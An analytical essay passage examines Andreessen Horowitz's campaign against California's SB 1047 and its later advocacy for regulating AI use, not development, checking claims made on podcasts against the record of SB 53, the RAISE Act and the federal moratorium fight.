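In May, Labenz discussed the bill with a supporter and an opponent on The Cognitive Revolution's *Emergency Pod*. His show belonged to Turpentine and not yet to a16z. The supporter was Nathan Calvin of the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, one of the bill's three co-sponsors, and the opponent was Dean Ball of the Mercatus Center, a think tank at George Mason University. Steve Newman, one of the creators of what became Google Docs, joined them.

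Calvin said he used GPT-4 every day and disliked unnecessary regulation. He worried that commercial pressure would push companies to release powerful models too fast, and he didn't want safety testing to depend on voluntary promises. He also thought waiting was risky, because passing a law and setting up an agency take a long time.

Ball compared AI to electricity, which has no single government department policing its use. He expected industries threatened by AI to turn a central regulator against it, much as licensing rules already protect some professions from competition. He also doubted that the bill would make anyone safer from foreign governments, since the Chinese Communist Party would ignore California's paperwork. He wanted at least one concrete example of a major problem before the state restricted AI.

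None of this depends on misreading the bill, but Ball had exaggerated too. When Wiener introduced the bill in February, Ball wrote in Hyperdimensional's *California's Effort to Strangle AI* that it would "effectively outlaw all new open source AI models".

All four returned in August for The Cognitive Revolution's *Final Analysis on CA's AI Bill SB 1047*. Calvin went through the amendments, many of which Anthropic had asked for. Besides the changes in the table, the amendments removed the proposed Frontier Model Division and required companies to publish redacted safety plans. According to Brookings, the state's attorney general could now sue only when a catastrophe had happened or was imminent, which made the bill considerably weaker.

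Labenz had nearly withdrawn his support earlier in the summer, because he thought one version gave too much power to the new board. Now he said that if he were governor he would sign. His remaining complaint was the opposite of a16z's. He thought the $10 million minimum for fine-tuning was too high and let companies that build products on other people's models off too lightly. He gave Ball and other critics credit for improving the bill. Ball remained opposed, and after the veto he still called it "a sweeping bill" in Hyperdimensional's *What Comes After SB 1047?*

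### The charge of deliberate deception

In *Lies and deception*, the journalists Shakeel Hashim and Garrison Lovely wrote that a16z's campaign rested on "misleading claims and outright lies", and that the firm had hired one of Newsom's closest advisers as a lobbyist. Their main evidence was the claims about proof and open source, but they also cited the letter saying that researchers had solved the "black box" problem. The firm and Casado didn't respond to their request for comment.

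Their evidence on the "prove" claim is strong, because the bill Midha was urging other people to read contained a clause that contradicts the claim. This shows that the claim was false, but it's much harder to show that he knew it was. Their case on open source is weaker, because they quoted Wiener's assurance that the amendment had made the shutdown rule "crystal clear", when that amendment had created the ambiguity Brookings described.

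Opposition extended well beyond a16z. OpenAI and Nancy Pelosi came out against the bill, and an *Open Letter* asking for a veto gathered 228 signatures, including several from Berkeley professors. Anthropic gave the bill lukewarm support. Its other supporters included more than a hundred employees of leading AI companies and the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio.

### The veto

Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September. In his *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) objected that it covered only the largest and most expensive models, which could give the public "a false sense of security" because smaller specialized models might be just as dangerous. He also complained that it ignored how people used a model, so a large system would face strict standards even for basic tasks. None of the four disputed claims was among his reasons.

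Newsom's second complaint is close to a16z's view that governments should regulate uses of AI. His first is nearly the opposite of the firm's complaint, because he worried that the bill covered too little. He also rejected the idea that there was no problem to solve, and wrote that California couldn't wait for a catastrophe before acting. A year later he signed a narrower bill by Wiener, SB 53.

It's hard to know how much a16z's campaign influenced Newsom, but *A16z's Martin Casado says he doesn't want to drive the AI regulation conversation anymore* (Brice, 2024), an article in Fortune, called it "a winning crusade". Casado had been one of the bill's loudest opponents, and at a Fortune conference in December 2024 he still called it the worst of the hundreds of AI bills in the country because it made developers liable. But he said that as a venture capitalist he was clearly biased, so "I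 should be a voice, but I should not drive the conversation". He admitted that he had been driving it on SB 1047, and he hoped that academics and technologists would advise policymakers from then on.

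## 2025: Torenberg's policy episodes and the case against regulating development

When Torenberg joined a16z in April 2025, federal policy had already moved much closer to the firm's view of AI. President Trump had revoked Biden's executive order on AI on his first day in office, and in July his administration published an AI Action Plan that favored rapid development and open models. Torenberg then hosted two episodes about this change and what a16z wanted next.

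The first, *The State of American AI Policy* (Casado, Midha and Torenberg 2025), came out on 15 August. According to its show notes, it covers how "doomerism" captured the debate and how China's progress helped change people's minds. The video version, a16z's *The Current Reality of American AI Policy* (2025), opens with a speaker saying that anyone who wants to abandon a 40-year-old approach to technology needs "a pretty damn good reason".

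Three weeks later Perault and McCune made the case at length in a16z's *The Little Tech Agenda for AI*. They said they spoke for startups that might have five people in a garage and no lawyer to read a bill.

### Existing law and its gaps

Perault had put the firm's slogan in writing that January, in *Regulate AI Use, Not AI Development* (Perault 2025). He wrote that no single law governs how people build computers, but someone who uses one to commit a crime is still liable. On Torenberg's show he applied this to AI, arguing that prosecutors and regulators can already act against people who use it to cheat consumers, violate civil rights or break criminal law. He said he had been asking people what this approach would miss and had heard few clear answers.

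His main example was Colorado, where a 2024 law tells companies to work out whether their AI systems are "high-risk" and, if so, to assess them for bias. Perault preferred a proposal that just made it illegal to violate the state's anti-discrimination law with AI. A startup could follow that rule more easily, but somebody would still have to find the violations, and a rejected job applicant may not know that software made the decision. Perault acknowledged the difficulty on The Cognitive Revolution, telling Labenz that discrimination by AI won't always be obvious and that government lawyers will have to build cases. He wants enforcement agencies to have more money and technical training for this work. The assessments he dislikes would also give them some evidence.

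Torenberg asked whether any breakthrough could make laws about use inadequate. Perault thought it was "conceivable". He said existing law was a good place to start, but "it's probably not where we end".

### Marginal risk

To decide when new rules are needed, a16z looks at marginal risk, the risk a technology adds beyond what already exists without it. If a chatbot explains how to make a poison and any library has the same instructions, the marginal risk is small, even if the poison is deadly. Casado proposed this test in a16z's *Base AI Policy on Evidence, Not Existential Angst*, and Perault cited it in conversation with Torenberg.

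Casado went further in a16z's *How Should AI Be Regulated?* (January 2026). He said it might make sense to discuss rules on development if somebody showed that AI posed a danger that today's computer systems don't, but he thought nobody had shown this "at all". He cited Dawn Song, a computer scientist at Berkeley, who regards the size of the marginal risk as an open research question.

The test is a good way to choose what a rule should target. It's less useful for deciding whether to wait, because a risk of unknown size isn't necessarily small. The companies also hold much of the evidence, since they test their models before anyone else can. Song drew a different lesson from the same uncertainty. At the Fortune conference where she appeared with Casado, she complained of "a madness about AI regulation" but also wanted more transparency about how companies develop AI, according to Fortune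 (2024). Publishing test results would help researchers measure marginal risk, yet a16z opposes most laws that would require companies to do so.

### Licensing, nuclear power and China

Perault told Torenberg that he knew of little economic evidence that licensing helps competition. He said that data, computing power and skilled staff already cost so much that AI tends toward monopoly, and that a license would add another barrier. He found it odd that politicians who had complained about the lack of competition in social media were backing licenses for AI three years later.

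McCune cited nuclear power as a warning, saying that American policy had yielded "two, three new nuclear power plants" in the 50 years since the government set up its regulators. That count is too low. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission opened in 1975, and more than 50 reactors have started up since, though utilities had ordered nearly all of them earlier. McCune's number fits the period after 1996, when only three reactors opened. Regulation raised costs, but orders were already collapsing in the mid-1970s as growth in electricity demand slowed and borrowing became more expensive. The example does support the narrower point that an agency can stifle an industry without anyone intending it.

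If the same thing happened to AI, McCune said, "we lose to China". He also objected to rules that might stop American developers from releasing open models abroad, because foreign customers would then use Chinese ones. Torenberg added that the success of DeepSeek, a Chinese developer of open models, showed that secrecy hadn't kept the technology from China.

As evidence, Casado estimated in the January 2026 episode that 80 percent of the startups that pitch to him and use an open model use a Chinese one. He blamed uncertainty about regulation and the fear of copyright lawsuits for keeping American companies from releasing strong open models. But he also said that the leader in a technology usually keeps its products proprietary while the runner-up gives them away. That would explain much of the pattern without regulation, and no federal law had banned releasing model weights.

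### Acting before the harm

Perault compared rules on development to punishing people for crimes they haven't committed. He asked Torenberg to imagine the government collecting information about him, predicting that he would break the law, and acting before he did. Perault said people would find this frightening and that the prediction might be wrong.

Most safety law applies to everybody who does something dangerous and doesn't depend on a guess about anyone's character. Drunk driving is illegal even if the driver hits no one, and an aircraft maker has to test a new plane before it carries passengers. The comparison with predicted crime would fit a law that let officials block a company because they distrusted its founder.

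Labenz had pressed Perault on this a few months earlier. If a laboratory leak had caused the COVID pandemic, he said, fining the laboratory afterward would do nothing for the millions of dead. Economists have a related worry about "judgment-proof" defendants. A company can't pay more in damages than it owns, so the threat of a lawsuit does little to discourage it from risking a disaster that would cost far more than that.

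Perault called COVID "a perfect example" for his own side, because society hadn't responded by restricting biological research. He also said he knew little about how governments regulate such research. Biology doesn't support his case well, because the law does regulate development there, at least for the riskiest work. American laboratories that hold the most dangerous pathogens must register with the government, and their staff must pass security checks. In May 2025 Trump also ordered limits on federal funding for experiments that make pathogens more dangerous.

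Perault argued more convincingly that the proposed rules might not prevent much harm. He told Labenz that a company could publish a safety plan and still have accidents. Labenz agreed that such plans offered little protection but thought they would at least keep the public from "flying blind".

### Who frightened Washington?

McCune traced the push for regulation to a series of Senate hearings in the fall of 2023, where he said chief executives asked for regulation and spoke as if everyone would be dead in five years. His date was a few months late, since Altman testified in May and Amodei in July. In September, senators heard from Microsoft's president, and several chief executives attended a private forum. None of them told the Senate that everyone would die in five years. Amodei's closest warning was that AI might make large biological attacks much easier within two or three years.

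McCune gave even more credit to effective altruists, who he said had funded think tanks and nonprofits for ten years. He said the AI industry's political money was "dwarfed" by theirs. Stephen McAleese's *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation* (2023) estimated that Open Philanthropy, the movement's largest funder, had given roughly $340 million to AI safety since it began. Much of that paid for technical research, and charities can't legally spend grants on electing candidates.

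Leading the Future, a group of political funds that a16z helped start in August 2025, has raised over $140 million for elections and advocacy. Horowitz and Andreessen gave it $50 million in 2026. McCune may have been right about the decade before, when few companies lobbied on AI safety. But a total for research and advocacy over many years can't easily be compared with about a year of campaign money.

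Andreessen and Horowitz have often described a 2024 meeting with Biden administration officials. In their account, the officials expected only two or three large companies to compete in AI, under tight government control. Andreessen says they told him not to fund AI startups. McCune also said that he was in the room and that the founders' account was "a hundred percent true".

All three witnesses are from the same firm. In March 2025, the journalist Ezra Klein asked Ben Buchanan, Biden's former AI adviser, about the story. Buchanan didn't confirm it and pointed to the administration's record on competition. Biden's executive order told agencies to promote competition, and in July 2024 the Commerce Department advised against restricting open models for the time being. The administration never adopted the policy Andreessen describes, though an official may well have said something alarming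 in private.

The two guests also differed about motives. McCune said people had "weaponized" consumer safety and were raising money from it. Perault thought the earlier officials had acted "in good faith". He said many of them believed government had moved too slowly on social media and saw AI as a chance to do better.

### Thresholds and transparency

Labenz also asked about bills that apply only to the biggest developers. Their sponsors see this as a compromise, but Perault called it "the thing we fear most". He thought a law written for five or ten companies would help keep the number at five or ten. Labenz replied that the cost of training was already limiting the number. When he asks guests to name the top AI companies, they list three to ten.

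Perault said that if legislators wanted to spare small companies, they should set the threshold by revenue. A startup may raise $100 million and spend it all on training, while a company with large sales can afford lawyers. He also worried that New York's RAISE Act would add up a startup's spending on several $25 million models until it counted as a large developer. The bill that passed the legislature in June 2025 made this unlikely, because it counted only spending on "frontier models", which normally had to cost more than $100 million each. The threshold was only $5 million for models distilled from a frontier model (trained to imitate it), so his worry had some basis for those.

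Labenz also asked about a narrower rule that would make companies disclose what their most capable internal models could do. He cited Daniel Kokotajlo, a lead author of the forecasting scenario *AI 2027*, who predicted that the gap between those models and public ones would grow much wider. Perault thought many transparency rules would violate the First Amendment by forcing companies to speculate about future harm. He proposed a short fact sheet with details such as the date a model's training data ends. That date would help someone asking about last night's basketball game, but the fact sheet wouldn't address Labenz's concern about internal models.

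### SB 53 and the RAISE Act

On Torenberg's show, Perault said that none of the state bills a16z had expected to pass that year had become law. Newsom signed SB 53 about three weeks later. For that bill, Wiener had drawn on a report that Newsom commissioned after vetoing SB 1047. Fei-Fei Li, who had opposed SB 1047, was one of the report's lead authors. The report recommended requiring more transparency from companies and checking what they disclosed.

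SB 53 makes large developers publish their safety plans and report serious incidents to the state. They must also send the state summaries of any catastrophic risks they find in using their models internally, which is close to what Labenz wanted. Wiener presented the law as a way to reduce risk while supporting innovation.

Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, after negotiating changes that brought it closer to SB 53. Bores argued that the leading companies had already promised to write safety plans, and that a law would keep competitive pressure from leading them to break those promises.

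The main duties in both laws fall on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Perault had recommended that kind of threshold, but a16z still objected. In the 2026 a16z episode *Catching Up on the Current Moment in AI Policy*, McCune said that disclosure rules like SB 53's favor whoever has the most lawyers, and Perault said the firm would "strongly oppose" putting them in a federal law. The objection about lawyers made sense against a threshold based on training costs, but it makes much less sense against a law that spares companies with little revenue from most of its duties. a16z can still argue that the disclosures don't make anyone safer, and there isn't yet much evidence either way.

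### The moratorium and the fund

a16z would rather have Congress set the rules for development. In May 2025 the House passed a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws as part of a budget bill, but on 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. McCune blamed poor organization by its supporters and the "tentacles" of safety advocates, and said it took only one or two Republican senators to sink it. The final vote exaggerates the opposition, since a compromise had collapsed hours earlier and there was little left to defend. Still, 40 state attorneys general and 17 Republican governors had objected, and few of them could be called safety advocates.

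McCune complained that people wrongly thought the moratorium would block all state law. He was right that it exempted laws that apply to everyone, such as an ordinary fraud statute, but it would have blocked many laws written specifically for AI. McCune called the moratorium "the right thing to do", but it went further than the firm's position as Perault stated it in the 2026 episode, when he said that a16z had no objection to a state fraud law aimed at AI.

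Trump tried again with an executive order in December 2025, and the White House later sent Congress a framework for a national law that would override state AI laws imposing "undue burdens" but leave states their ordinary police powers. Andreessen now advises the president as a member of his science and technology council, according to CSIS's *Beyond P(doom)*. When McCune and Perault discussed the framework, Congress hadn't passed it. McCune said he wouldn't be surprised if a law took until the end of the year or another two years.

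Perault also argues that the Constitution already limits state laws whose burdens on the rest of the country clearly exceed their local benefits. The doctrine is real, but it's hard to win a case with it. In 2023 the Supreme Court let California ban the sale of pork from cruelly confined pigs, even though nearly all the farms affected were in other states.

Leading the Future opposed Bores's run for Congress. By late October 2026 it had spent $8.16 million against him, more than five times what it spent on any other candidate. Its other main donors include OpenAI president Greg Brockman, an awkward ally for a campaign on behalf of Little Tech. Perault had told Torenberg that a16z would side with big companies whenever it agreed with them.

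### Two remarks, a year later

Torenberg said that AI wasn't making criminals or terrorists a thousand times more effective, and that bioterrorism or serious cyberattacks with AI seemed "very far away". Shortly before the episode, Anthropic had reported that a criminal used its model Claude to steal data from at least 17 organizations and extort them. That September, Chinese state hackers used Claude to carry out most of a spying campaign against about 30 targets.

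In April 2026 Anthropic limited access to a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, because it was so good at hacking. Epoch AI (June 2026), in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?*, found that the model's ability to exploit software flaws was about seven months ahead of the trend, while the practical gain in finding flaws was unclear. This is not a thousandfold increase, but "very far away" was a bad forecast for cyberattacks. The evidence is also relevant to Casado's claim, made three months before the Mythos announcement, that nobody had shown any new risk.

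The firm's shows kept making the same case. In July 2026, *Steven Sinofsky* (Sinofsky, Jaffee and Puccini 2026) discussed whether existing laws already cover many AI risks, and Sinofsky argued that governments were rushing to regulate what they didn't understand. A day earlier, *Ben Horowitz* (Horowitz, Jaffee and Puccini 2026) presented open models as critical for security and competition.

Perault's remark that few people still wanted licensing was out of date in less than a year. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed an industry body that could withdraw a model's certification, and Amodei supported a similar body in August 2026, according to The Cognitive Revolution's *AI in the AM* (2026). Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026) then called for government power to block risky training runs and suggested a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much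 stronger model helps build the next one. This is much closer to a license than anything in SB 53, though not quite one, because a developer could go ahead unless the government objected.

It would probably count as licensing by a16z's own definition. In the 2026 policy episode, Perault said he hears "licensing" whenever a developer must reach a certain score on a government test before releasing a model. He was more open to a choice of several affordable tests, with the results published so that customers could compare models. McCune was willing to make the government's AI testing center permanent.

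But Perault had become less receptive to voluntary certification. In 2025 he told Labenz that he saw "lots of promising things" in SB 813, a California bill offering certified developers some protection from lawsuits. A year later he described that kind of exchange as another form of licensing, while conceding that this was "probably not exactly the right term". Both times he worried that large companies would buy the protection and startups couldn't afford it.
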